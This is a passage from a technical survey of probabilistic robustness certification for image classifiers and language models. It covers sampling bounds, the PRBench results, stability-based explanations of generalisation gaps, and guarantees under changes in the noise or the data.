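A common shortcut is to compare the raw share of failures with the tolerance. According to Mu and Lim, Robey and colleagues did this with 100 draws per picture. At a tolerance of 0.01, a picture passes if it has at most one failure. A picture with a true failure probability of 0.02 should fail but passes 40% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.005 should pass but fails 9% of the time. The measured share of pictures that pass can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many pictures lie on each side of the tolerance. Testing more pictures doesn't remove this bias.

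For the tail-average loss, the bias always makes the model look better than it is. The loss is a minimum over the cut-off α, and the minimum of a noisy estimate is, on average, no higher than the true minimum. For example, a picture with p = 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.05 has a tail-average loss of 0.6. With 20 draws, a single failure raises the estimate to 1, so the estimate averages 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 0.46. With one draw, the estimate of each of the three losses is 1 if the draw fails and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.03.

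### Failures too rare to count

When failures are one in a million, plain sampling spends almost all its draws on perturbations that reveal nothing. Multilevel splitting, which *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a chain of commoner ones. Give each perturbation a score, such as the highest score of any wrong class minus that of the correct class, so that the network fails when the score reaches 0. Then choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. The failure probability is

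p = Pr[score ≥ L₁] × Pr[score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[score ≥ 0 | score ≥ L_{K−1}].

If a tenth of the samples pass each of six levels, the estimate of p is one in a million. At each level, the algorithm keeps the samples that reached it and moves them at random to produce new ones above the same level. If the samples were independent, 1,000 per level would estimate p with a standard error of about 23% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 19 million draws for the same precision.

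Zhao lists a more efficient variant, "last particle", which repeatedly replaces only the lowest-scoring sample. If the replacements were independent, the number needed before every sample fails would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p), where N is the number of samples. With 100 samples and p of one in a million, this would take about 1,400 replacements and give a 95% upper limit of about 1.8 times the estimate. In practice, the replacements start from existing samples, so they aren't independent. If no sample reaches a separate region of failures, the estimate will be too low, with no visible sign of the error.

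Gradients can speed up the search. *Stein Variational Rare Event Simulation* (2023) moves samples towards the failure region through a series of invertible transformations. Invertibility lets the method track how densely it samples each region, so it can reweight the samples to get an unbiased estimate of p. But an unbiased estimate can be far too low in most runs if it is very high in a few, so it is not a safe upper limit on p. Markov's inequality gives a lower limit, because it implies that the estimate exceeds 20 times p at most 5% of the time.

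Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid sampling altogether. Verification methods can place a linear function c + a·u below the network's margin for every perturbation u in a given range. If the noise in each pixel is independent, has mean zero and never exceeds r, Hoeffding's inequality gives, for two classes,

p ≤ exp( −c² / (2r²‖a‖₂²) ).

When c is six times r‖a‖₂, p is at most about one in 66 million. To guarantee that no perturbation fails, c would have to exceed r‖a‖₁, which can be up to 55 times r‖a‖₂ for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The bound on p is proven, but computing it requires access to the weights, and it is loose when the linear function lies far below the true margin. Allowing a failure probability of at most 0.01%, Weng and colleagues certified noise limits that were larger than the worst-case method's by up to 78.9% on small networks and up to 32.8% on large ones.

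### From single inputs to an average over inputs

The 1,215 draws per picture certify 10,000 particular pictures. Usually we want to limit the share of future pictures above the tolerance, and 299 draws are enough for that.

Give each test picture 299 fresh draws and count it as a failure if any draw fails. A picture with p above 0.01 fails this check with probability at least 0.95. If T is the threshold loss and F is the expected share of pictures that fail the check, then F is at least 0.95T, so

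T ≤ F / 0.95.

F is an average over independent pictures, so the test-set bound applies to it. If 10% of 10,000 pictures fail the check, T is at most (10% + 1.2%)/0.95, or 11.8%, at 95% confidence. Some checks of individual pictures will be wrong, but dividing by 0.95 allows for that.

Mu and Lim go in the other direction, using tests of individual pictures to bound the averaged loss. With their default settings of 0.1 for both the tolerance and the error rate of each test, a network that passed on every picture would be guaranteed only 73.6% accuracy under noise. Stricter settings raise this figure, but testing one random perturbation of each of 10,000 pictures would already guarantee 99.97% if the network made no errors. Mu and Lim's method is more useful for combining sampled results with formal proofs for individual pictures.

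*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to random typos and formatting changes in prompts. It certifies a prompt if the model's margin is large enough that at most 10% of random changes would alter the answer, and uses held-out prompts to extend the result to new ones. For Qwen-3-8B under formatting changes, 9.4% of prompts were certified on average, which gave a guaranteed accuracy of 2.0% on new, randomly changed prompts. Correcting for the average shift the changes cause in the model's outputs raised these figures to 55.7% and 37.9%. The certificates are conservative, since accuracy on certified prompts was close to 100%. The guarantee is also limited by sample size, because only 30 of the 200 examples per task were reserved for extending it to new prompts, and Hoeffding's allowance for 30 examples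 is 22 percentage points.

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) measure the distance from each sampled input to the nearest perturbation that changes its label. From one sample, they obtain a minimum distance for every level of the network's confidence in its prediction. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, fewer than 1% of the inputs at or above a given confidence level should have a label-changing perturbation closer than that level's minimum distance. This takes 989,534 samples, whatever the architecture. Much of that number comes from covering all confidence levels and distances at once. For a single confidence level and distance chosen in advance, about 46,000 samples without a counterexample would be enough.

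The guarantees were consistent with the test data in 211 of 230 trials. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs, so Blohm and colleagues generated the extra samples they needed by adding Gaussian noise to validation images. Noisy copies of one photograph are not independent samples, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments. On CIFAR-10, they also searched for the nearest failure with PGD, which can miss closer ones.

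Averaging over inputs can also greatly reduce the computation needed for certification. Randomised smoothing needs about 2,000 passes through the network for each picture. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace its certificate with a one-pass check, and run randomised smoothing only on 200 to 500 unlabelled held-out pictures to set the check's cut-off. A future picture is as likely as any of these to be the one the check gets wrong, so the cut-off can limit how often the check approves a picture whose label an attacker has changed.

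On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Zargarbashi and colleagues set this limit at 5% for attacks of length 0.14. The check that needs less computation approved 56.1% of pictures, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, and 2.3% of all pictures were false approvals. The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and future pictures, so the rate of false approvals can exceed 5% for an unlucky calibration set or a single class.

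### What bounds from training data add

The usual objection to relying on held-out data is that those examples can't be used for training. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a PAC-Bayesian bound avoids this, because it allows training on every example. This matters most when labelled data are scarce, but even then the advantage is small. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared PAC-Bayesian and test-set bounds on small artificial problems with one-dimensional inputs. The PAC-Bayesian bounds could compete with a simplified test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound was tighter.

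Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) compared PAC-Bayesian and test-set bounds in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, using language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They fine-tuned existing judges, and the PAC-Bayesian penalty for each grew with the compressed length of its changes, which could be as little as 80 bits. On the Egida dataset, with 792 training examples, the PAC-Bayesian bound was up to 27 percentage points tighter when they held out very little data. Holding out about 10%, or 79 examples, was enough to make the test-set bound tighter. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, 1% was enough. These figures concern ordinary errors, and the PAC-Bayesian penalty would be far larger for a network trained from scratch.

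The better reply is that a test-set bound can't show which property of a model or training method made it generalise. The bound depends only on the number of errors and the number of test examples, so two models with equal test error get the same bound even if one needs a thousand times as many bits to describe. Alquier adds that a numerical certificate doesn't show whether the error is the lowest that the class of models can achieve.

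A bound computed from training data can also serve as a training objective, as in Viallard and colleagues' work, or help choose between models, although the evidence that choosing this way improves accuracy is weak. When Lamb and colleagues picked the judge with the tightest PAC-Bayesian bound, its average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they picked by held-out error.

For a finished network, testing on held-out data is mostly enough, because a few thousand fresh pictures give a tighter guarantee than any bound from training data discussed so far. But both kinds of guarantee assume that future pictures and noise come from the same distributions as the sample, so a network that passes 299 draws of uniform noise on every test picture could still fail on motion blur.

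## How large is the gap in trained networks, and does the stability of training explain it?

In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the generalisation gap directly for more than 220 trained networks by comparing each network's results on training and test pictures. Their benchmark, PRBench, covers 13 training methods, seven image datasets and ten architectures, from a four-layer convolutional network to a vision transformer with 307 million weights. Outside MNIST, the training noise and attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests drew 100 random perturbations per picture at that radius and at three larger ones.

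The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tested with uniform noise. The gap is in percentage points. The last column is test accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robustness at 0.03 | Robustness at 0.12 | Gap at 0.03 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 47.07 | 6.24 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 70.48 | 4.83 | 0.0 |
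| Tail-average loss (CVaR) | 89.91 | 98.67 | 68.27 | 3.90 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 99.63 | 94.85 | 11.40 | 46.34 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 99.27 | 93.24 | 5.26 | 48.41 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 99.63 | 94.72 | 7.28 | 44.77 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 99.68 | 95.46 | 11.69 | 44.01 |

The last four methods are forms of adversarial training. ALP penalises changes in the network's output under attack. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues devised, uses attacks that change the output probabilities as much as possible instead of raising the loss. AT-PR trains for probabilistic robustness.

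Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product, and usually more of it than methods designed for that purpose. They also conclude that noise-based methods consistently have smaller gaps. Both conclusions depend on which images are included in the measurements.

### What the gap counts

PRBench measures robustness only on pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise, and defines the gap as training robustness minus test robustness. For the ordinarily trained network, test robustness is 97.64% and the gap is 6.24%, which would put training robustness at an impossible 103.88%. PRBench evidently computes the gap over all pictures instead.

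To make the two comparable, we can multiply robustness by clean accuracy. This gives the share of noisy test pictures that the network gets right, excluding a few that it gets right only with noise. For ordinary training the share is 92.6%, and adding the gap gives a plausible 98.9% on the training set.

Most of the gap comes from the difference between training and test accuracy on clean pictures. The network trained with PGD keeps 99.63% of its correct test predictions under noise of radius 0.03. Even if it kept every correct training prediction, noise would account for less than 0.4 of the 11.4 points. For the ordinarily trained network, noise accounts for at most 2.4 of the 6.24 points. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's results fit this, since their adversarially trained network had the same gap on noisy pictures as on clean ones.

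The same multiplication changes the ranking of the methods. These are the shares of all noisy test pictures classified correctly, in per cent, at each radius of uniform noise:

| Training method | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| Tail-average loss (CVaR) | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
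| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

At the training radius, even ordinary training beats every adversarial method by more than five points. Training on Gaussian noise leads at 0.08 and 0.10, and adversarial training moves ahead only at 0.12, about four times the training radius. Adversarial training never moves ahead for the largest vision transformer, which was pre-trained on other data. At 0.12, that model classifies 89.1% of noisy pictures correctly after training on uniform noise, 86.7% after ordinary training and 85.6% after PGD.

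Robustness therefore comes with a loss of clean accuracy. Someone who expects noise well beyond the training radius may still accept that loss.

PRBench also tested with Gaussian and Laplace noise. The type of noise hardly affects the gap at 0.03, which stays between 6.2 and 6.4 points for ordinary training and between 11.2 and 11.4 for PGD. It matters more at 0.12, where the network trained on uniform noise is 70.5% robust to uniform noise but only 49.3% to Gaussian and 48.1% to Laplace noise. The PGD network's robustness falls much less, from 94.9% under uniform noise to 91.5% under Gaussian and 91.3% under Laplace noise. All of these networks are less robust to Gaussian noise than to uniform noise of the same nominal radius, so Gaussian noise is probably stronger on average, which may be why training on it works better at the larger radii.

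### Small gaps that are not good news

The tail-average loss has the smallest gap in the first table because its network fits the training data less well. The network gets about 92.6% of noisy training pictures right, compared with 98.2% after training on uniform noise, and its test result is lower too.

ALP is a more extreme case. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, ALP has a gap of 3.65 points and a clean test accuracy of 43.7%, while training on uniform noise has a gap of 24.84 points and a clean accuracy of 74.9%. Two other adversarial methods also have smaller gaps than noise training on this dataset, so noise-based methods don't have a consistent advantage across PRBench.

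A faster version of adversarial training shows the same effect without a loss of test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues combined TRADES, which penalises changes in output under attack, with a method that filters the training examples, and this cut training time by a third. The gap at 0.03 fell from 9.62 to 4.57 points, slightly below that of uniform noise. It narrowed mainly because the implied training accuracy on noisy pictures fell from about 93% to 88%, while test accuracy on noisy pictures barely changed, at about 83%.

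### Two papers, two denominators

The choice of denominator also explains part of PRBench's disagreement with Robey and colleagues, who found that training on the tail-average loss beat adversarial training. Both papers report the share of test pictures that pass the threshold at tolerance ρ, but Robey and colleagues divide by all test pictures, while PRBench leaves out those that the network gets wrong without noise.

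Zhang and colleagues defend leaving out the pictures that the network gets wrong by arguing that a network shouldn't get credit for sticking to a wrong answer. That principle is good, but Robey and colleagues' measure already follows it, because it compares predictions with the correct label. Leaving those pictures out removes failures from the score. A classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 photograph a cat is right on 10% of them, yet it is perfectly robust under PRBench's measure.

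The table shows both measures for both papers, as percentages, at a tolerance of 0.01. Multiplying or dividing by clean accuracy converts one measure into the other. The conversion is exact except for the rare images that pass even though the network misclassifies the clean version.

| Training method | Robey and colleagues, all pictures | Same, correct pictures only | PRBench, all pictures | Same, correct pictures only |
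|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
| Random noise | 79.2 | 84.1 | 89.4 | 94.9 |
| Tail-average loss (CVaR) | 88.6 | 94.4 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
| PGD | 82.3 | 97.6 | 82.2 | 98.0 |
| TRADES | 78.7 | 97.8 | 81.9 | 98.2 |

In both papers, adversarial training does best when only correctly classified images are counted, but one of the noise-based methods does better when all images are counted. Each paper's main finding therefore depends partly on which measure it uses.

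The results still conflict on which noise-based method is best. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, adding random noise to the training images made almost no difference, but the tail-average loss gained nine points. In PRBench, random noise gained four points, and the tail-average loss did worse than ordinary training. Wang, Webb and Rainforth also found that training on noise helps. The value of ρ used in training may explain some of the difference, because the algorithm is sensitive to it and Robey and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. Both papers are affected by the bias from using only 100 draws per image.

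In Robey and colleagues' tables, the tail-average loss has its largest lead on CIFAR-10, where it beats the best adversarial method by 5.7 points. On SVHN the network passes on 91.7% of test pictures, against 89.9% for the best alternative, and on MNIST the lead is 0.2 points. They also say their method needs much less computation than adversarial training, but PRBench measured 61 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 for the tail-average loss, 30 for PGD and 3 for random noise.

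### How stability limits the gap

The Rademacher bounds depend on the class of networks and the loss, not on the training method. They therefore can't explain why adversarial training produces an 11-point gap on clean images when ordinary training of the same architecture produces a gap of about five points. Uniform stability could in principle explain the difference, because it is a property of the training method.

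Suppose we train one network on a sample of n examples and another on a copy of the sample in which a fresh picture replaces one example. Training is uniformly stable if the two networks' losses on any picture differ by at most some small amount s, on average over the randomness in training. The replaced example is a training picture for the first network and a new picture for the second, so leaving it out of training raises its loss by at most s on average. The same holds for every example, so the average generalisation gap is at most s.

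Hardt, Recht and Singer used this idea in 2016 to analyse stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example to lower the loss. Xiao and coauthors extended the analysis to adversarial training in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues build on that version.

If the algorithm runs on both samples with the same random order, the two networks have identical weights until the replaced example comes up, which happens with probability 1/n at each step. If the length of the loss gradient never exceeds λ, a step of size a on that example moves the two sets of weights apart by at most 2aλ.

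On every other step, both networks see the same example. Write w and w′ for their weights, and suppose that the gradients satisfy

‖∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ + J.

If J is zero, the loss is β-smooth, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient and the existing distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + aβ. If J is positive, the gradient can jump even when the weights almost coincide, and a shared example can add as much as aJ to the distance.

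Combining the two kinds of step, the expected distance D_t after t steps satisfies

D_{t+1} ≤ ( 1 + (1 − 1/n) aβ ) D_t + a( J + 2λ/n ).

The effect of the replaced example is scaled by 1/n because training rarely uses that example. The jump arises on steps that use a shared example, which is nearly all of them, so it has no 1/n factor.

With step sizes of at most c/t and a loss between 0 and 1, adding up T steps gives an average gap of at most

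1/n + (2λ² + nλJ) / (β(n − 1)) · T^(cβ).

The 1/n accounts for the replaced example coming up in the first step. With λ = β = 1, c = 1/2, n = 50,000 and T = 40,000, the bound is 0.8 percentage points if there is no jump. A jump of 0.01 adds 200 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous, and more data would not reduce this added part.

### Why attacks cause jumps and averages do not

Suppose the loss at perturbation u is 1 + wu, where w is a single weight and u lies between −1 and 1. This loss is smooth in w for every fixed u. The worst perturbation is u = 1 when w is positive and u = −1 when w is negative, so the worst-case loss is 1 + |w|. Its slope jumps from −1 to 1 as w increases through zero, because the worst perturbation changes sign there.

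If u is uniform noise, the averaged loss is 1 for every w, so it has no jump. In general, the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the averaged loss has the same λ and β as the ordinary loss, with J = 0. Training on random noise therefore has the same stability bound as ordinary training.

For adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues bound the jump by a constant plus a term proportional to the attack radius. The constant is an artefact, since adversarial training at radius zero is ordinary training and has no jump. Their proof gives a bound that shrinks to zero with the radius if we assume that small changes to the network's input change its outputs only slightly.

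They also prove a version for methods such as ALP that penalise changes in output. In this version, the jump can be smaller if ν, the largest change in output probabilities that an allowed perturbation can cause, is small. They suggest that training with the penalty makes ν small, and that this explains why PGD has the largest gap under attack (25.0 points, against 16.1 for TRADES and 8.4 for ALP). But their ν is a maximum over all permitted weights, including those that training never reaches, so training can't reduce it. The argument would need a ν that covers only the weights training visits.

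### Is the tail-average loss smooth?

Zhang and colleagues claim that the tail-average loss is also smooth, with a constant of max(λ, β). If they are right, it shares this property with the loss under random noise.

The example above contradicts the claim. For uniform u, the worst fraction ρ of perturbations lies at one end of the interval, and the tail-average loss is

1 + (1 − ρ)|w|.

At ρ = 0.05, the slope jumps from −0.95 to 0.95 at w = 0, nearly as far as for the worst case. It jumps because the set of worst perturbations depends on the weights and switches from one end of the interval to the other as w crosses 0.

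The proof is wrong because it only shows that two gradients differ by at most max(λ, β), however close the weights are. Smoothness requires the difference to vanish as the weights approach each other, so a constant bound plays the same role as J. The proof also treats the cut-off α as fixed, but the best α changes with the weights.

A weaker version of the claim holds in high dimensions. Let the loss be 1 + w·u, where w has d weights and the perturbation u is Gaussian noise of typical length ε. The worst-case loss for attacks of length ε is 1 + ε‖w‖₂, and the tail-average loss at ρ = 0.05 is about 1 + 2.06·ε‖w‖₂/√d. Both losses have a gradient that jumps at w = 0, where all perturbations give the same loss, but for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the tail-average jump is about 27 times smaller. Away from such ties, a small change in the weights can move only perturbations with losses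 close to the cut-off into or out of the tail, so the gradient usually changes gradually.

The training algorithm is less smooth than this because, at small tolerances, it minimises the largest of just 20 random losses. The draw that gives the largest loss can switch abruptly as the weights change.

### Does stability account for the measurements?

Stability predicts the right direction for PGD on CIFAR-10. The analysis bounds the distance between two sets of weights, so it applies to any loss that changes gradually with the weights, whether on clean, noisy or attacked images. An unstable training method can therefore produce a gap on all three. This fits the finding that most of the gap under noise after adversarial training is also present on clean images.

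The theorem is much weaker as an explanation of the gap's size. It assumes a step size of at most c/t at step t, but PRBench trained its networks with a step size of 0.01 for the first 75 of 100 passes through the data. With batches of 128 pictures, that schedule requires a c of about 290. The theorem also requires cβ to be at most 1, so β would have to be below 0.0035. Most of the tested networks use kinked activation functions, for which no finite β exists, even under ordinary training.

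The jump term is also too large, because the proof assumes that the worst perturbation switches fully at every step. Xiao, Fan and colleagues' Rademacher bound for the worst-case loss shrinks like 1/√n, so with enough data the true gap must fall well below the jump term, which does not shrink with n.

The results for ALP and filtered TRADES fit the theory least well. Both methods train on attacked pictures and so have a jump, yet their gaps can be smaller than those of noise training. How closely a network fits its training data seems to matter at least as much as whether its objective is smooth. A more direct test would be to replace one training picture, retrain with the same random order and measure how far the weights move under each method.

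### Adversarial training aimed at probabilistic robustness

PGD searches for a perturbation with a high loss, but that perturbation may lie in a tiny region of failures that random noise almost never hits. AT-PR, which an overlapping team introduced in 2025, searches for the widest failure region instead. It runs several PGD attacks from random starting points (five in PRBench). From each failing perturbation, it follows the gradient until the network's label becomes correct and measures the distance travelled. It trains on the perturbation with the longest distance, since removing a wide failure region should lower the failure probability p the most.

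On CIFAR-10, AT-PR was 2.5 points more accurate than PGD on clean images and almost equally robust on the images it classified correctly. Its generalisation gap at 0.03 was 11.69 points, compared with 11.40 for PGD, and training took about five times as long. The stability theorem gives no reason to expect a smaller gap. Its proof relies only on the fact that two allowed perturbations can't be far apart, so the same bound holds regardless of how training selects the perturbations.

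The gaps are not always so close. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, the gap was 35.3 points with AT-PR and 15.6 with PGD. AT-PR still had higher clean test accuracy, at 62.0% against 48.8%.

A newer method, from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, samples perturbations by combining gradient steps with random noise. It looks for perturbations that have a high loss but stay near the image, then gives less weight to those with extreme losses. The paper's comparison tables report only test results, so they don't show the generalisation gap.

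For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the new method's robustness at a radius of 0.2 was 80.6%, against 77.0% for PGD and 78.2% for AT-PR. Under a PGD attack, it classified 32.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. The robustness figures exceed clean accuracy, so they too evidently leave out misclassified pictures. If we multiply them by clean accuracy, the method still leads at 0.2 in all four combinations of network and dataset, but at 0.1 it falls behind CLP in all four. CLP is a relative of ALP that trains on clean pictures with a penalty for changes under attack. The comparison doesn't include training on random noise alone, the strongest approach in PRBench at moderate radii.

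The weighting is the part of the method that comes from the theory, but it is doubtful that it has much effect in practice. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that, with the exact weights, the training gradient converges to the gradient of the averaged loss under random noise. The exact method would then be a complicated way of training on noise, and would be as stable as noise training. In practice they use one perturbation per picture and weights proportional to exp(−βf), where f is the loss and β is small, such as 0.001. Two pictures whose losses differ by 10 then get weights that differ by only 1%, so the method is close to unweighted adversarial training.

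Removing the weights nevertheless lowered robustness at 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, but made no difference for a ResNet-18 (59.8% in both cases). A 1% change in weights seems too small to explain a three-point drop. The tables give only one figure per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could be the cause.

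## Does the guarantee survive a change in the data or in the noise?

The guarantees so far can fail if the inputs come from a new population, such as another hospital's patients, or if the noise changes. A change of noise is easier to test for, because a noisy picture keeps its label. Anyone who can simulate the new noise can add it to the old labelled test pictures and apply the test-set bound again. Testing on a new population requires newly labelled pictures. Theorems about transfer are therefore most useful when the new noise is unknown or the new data is unlabelled.

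### Two simple transfer bounds

Suppose an input has failure probability p under the old noise and p′ under the new noise. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Failure is an event, so

p′ ≤ p + TV.

Now suppose that no perturbation is more than b times as likely under the new noise as under the old. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing perturbations gives

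p′ ≤ b·p.

With b = 3, a failure rate of 1% becomes at most 3%. The TV bound can be far weaker here, because two distributions with b = 3 can have a TV of up to 2/3, which would allow a failure rate of 68%. The TV bound is stronger when, for example, the new noise is the old noise 98% of the time and a new kind of lens flare the other 2%. Then b is infinite, but TV is at most 0.02, so p′ is at most 3%.

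Averaging both inequalities over inputs extends them to the averaged loss. For the threshold loss, we have to tighten the tolerance. With b = 3, p′ can exceed 0.05 only if p exceeds 0.0167, so the share of inputs that fail at 0.05 under the new noise is at most the share that fail at 0.0167 under the old noise. Certifying a single picture at the stricter tolerance takes 179 draws without a failure, instead of 59.

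The Rademacher bounds for the tail-average loss already cover some changes of noise. If the density ratio is at most b, the largest possible p′ is min(1, bp), which is the tail-average loss at a tolerance of 1/b. A bound on the tail-average loss at a tolerance of 0.05 therefore also bounds the averaged loss under every noise distribution with b up to 20, even if that distribution differs from picture to picture.

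The same inequalities apply when the population changes, with labelled inputs in place of perturbations. If no labelled scan is more than twice as likely at the new hospital than at the old one, each of the three losses at most doubles. When the population and the noise both change, the ratios multiply. For example, if the ratio is at most 2 for the scans and 3 for the noise, an averaged loss of 1% rises to at most 6%.

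### Why density ratios explode in high dimensions

If the noise is independent across pixel values, the density ratio for a perturbation is the product of the ratios for its values. Suppose engineers test a network with uniform noise, and the real noise is also uniform but has a limit about 1% smaller. Each value within the smaller limit is 1.01 times as likely as in the test. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, b is 1.01 to the power 3,072, or about 19 trillion.

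If the real limit is 1% larger instead, almost every new perturbation contains at least one value outside the old limit. The ratio is infinite and TV is almost exactly 1, so both bounds are vacuous.

Actual failure rates change far less. A linear classifier sums many small, independent noise terms, so its margin is approximately Gaussian. With 1% more noise, a failure rate of 1% rises to about 1.06%. For the CIFAR-10 network that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested, doubling the noise limit from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the failure rate from 0.70% to 2.74%.

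We get a much tighter bound by comparing the distributions of the margin, since failure depends only on the margin. For the linear classifier, the total variation distance between the old and new margin distributions is about 0.005, which limits the new failure rate to 1.5%. This comparison is harder for a neural network because there is no simple formula for its margin under noise. We could estimate the margin's distribution by sampling the new noise, but we could use the same samples to estimate the failure rate directly.

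### Training on one noise and testing on another

Wang, Webb and Rainforth measured how well networks trained under one noise distribution perform under others. They trained networks with one hidden layer on clean MNIST images, on images with uniform noise with limits of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and on images with Cauchy noise, which produces occasional very large values. They then tested every network under uniform noise with limits from 0.001 to 0.7.

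Networks trained on stronger noise did better under strong noise but worse on clean images. The improvements were often more than tenfold. The network trained on Cauchy noise also did reasonably well under uniform noise, which it had not been trained on.

They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with two noise limits. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Uniform noise up to 0.157 | Uniform noise up to 0.5 |
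|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Uniform noise up to 0.157 | 92.4 | 76.0 |
| Uniform noise up to 0.5 | 88.1 | 89.9 |
| PGD, limit 0.157 | 88.1 | 86.1 |

Training on noise that is too strong loses 4.3 points under the weaker noise, while training on noise that is too weak loses 13.9 points under the stronger noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth therefore recommend a training distribution that gives some probability to every perturbation of concern. The density ratio supports this recommendation, since it is infinite if the new noise includes perturbations the old noise never produced. But it can't explain how well the Cauchy network did. If the noise was independent in each pixel, the ratio between uniform noise with a limit of 0.7 and their Cauchy noise is finite but exceeds 10^408.

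The loss from a change of noise also appears on the training pictures, so it is not a generalisation gap. When the noise limit rose from 0.157 to 0.5, the network trained on the weaker noise fell from 98.1% to 79.9% on its own training pictures, while its gap between training and test pictures shrank from 5.7 points to 3.9. More training pictures with the same weak noise would therefore probably not help much. PRBench's tests under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise show a similar loss at large radii.

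### Treating the noise as unknown

Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a noise distribution in advance. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest probability of a correct prediction under any distribution in an admissible set,

min over ω of Pr[ h(x + u) = y ], with u drawn from ω,

where every ω stays within a fixed limit per pixel. (Strictly the minimum is an infimum.) They prove that this value lies between adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness under any single admissible distribution. If the set includes distributions that always return the same perturbation, the value equals adversarial robustness.

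Excluding those distributions is not enough to separate the measure from adversarial robustness. If the failing perturbations around a picture fill even a tiny volume, a continuous distribution can put all its probability there. The two then differ only if something stops the noise from concentrating. A cap of b on the density ratio would do this, and the lowest probability of a correct prediction would then be one minus the tail-average loss at a tolerance of 1/b.

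In practice, the restriction comes from how the researchers search for the noise. They draw samples from a mixture of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians in 128 or 256 dimensions, enlarge each sample to the size of the picture by smooth interpolation, and squash it to fit the pixel limit. A small network sets the mixture's parameters, which may depend on the picture, its label, both or neither. The researchers train this network for 50 passes through the training data to make a frozen classifier fail, then measure the classifier's failure rate on test pictures.

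These are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with seven Gaussians. They give the percentage of correct predictions that survive the noise.

| Noise | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.71 | 99.30 | 97.26 |
| Learned, same for all pictures | 97.51 | 91.10 | 73.25 |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57 | 86.51 | 64.88 |
| Learned, depends on the picture | 98.67 | 95.01 | 84.17 |
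| Learned, depends on both | 96.77 | 90.98 | 76.27 |
| PGD attack | 34.91 | 6.33 | 0.05 |

At 16/255, learned noise can therefore cause more than ten times as many failures as uniform noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the same architecture kept 95.2% of its correct predictions under uniform noise but only 53.2% under learned noise.

The table also shows that the search often stops well short of the minimum. Noise that is the same for all pictures is a special case of noise that may depend on the picture, so the true minimum for picture-dependent noise can't be higher. Yet its measured value is 84.17%, against 73.25% for noise that is the same for all pictures. Noise that may depend on both the picture and the label should likewise do at least as much damage as noise that depends only on the label, but it does less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger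 dependence consistently lowers the estimate, which these figures contradict. When they searched directly over pixels, the label-dependent value at 16/255 fell from 64.88% to 36.92%.

Their theorems don't close this gap. They show that training approaches a point where the gradient is small, which need not be the minimum. They also show that restricting the search to mixtures raises the minimum by at most the largest total variation distance between an admissible distribution and its nearest mixture, but that distance can be close to 1. None of the theorems bounds the generalisation gap.

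The estimate is conservative compared with uniform noise, but it is not a lower limit on robustness, because the failure rate may be much higher under the worst admissible distribution. The test-set bound applies to the learned noise because the researchers fix that noise before testing, so it can guarantee a maximum failure rate under that one distribution.

Noise outside the pixel limit can also be worse. Mild motion blur lowered accuracy more than the learned noise did in all four networks trained normally on Tiny ImageNet. The ResNet18 kept only 33.8% of its clean accuracy under blur, compared with 53.2% under learned noise.

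### The worst of several noise distributions

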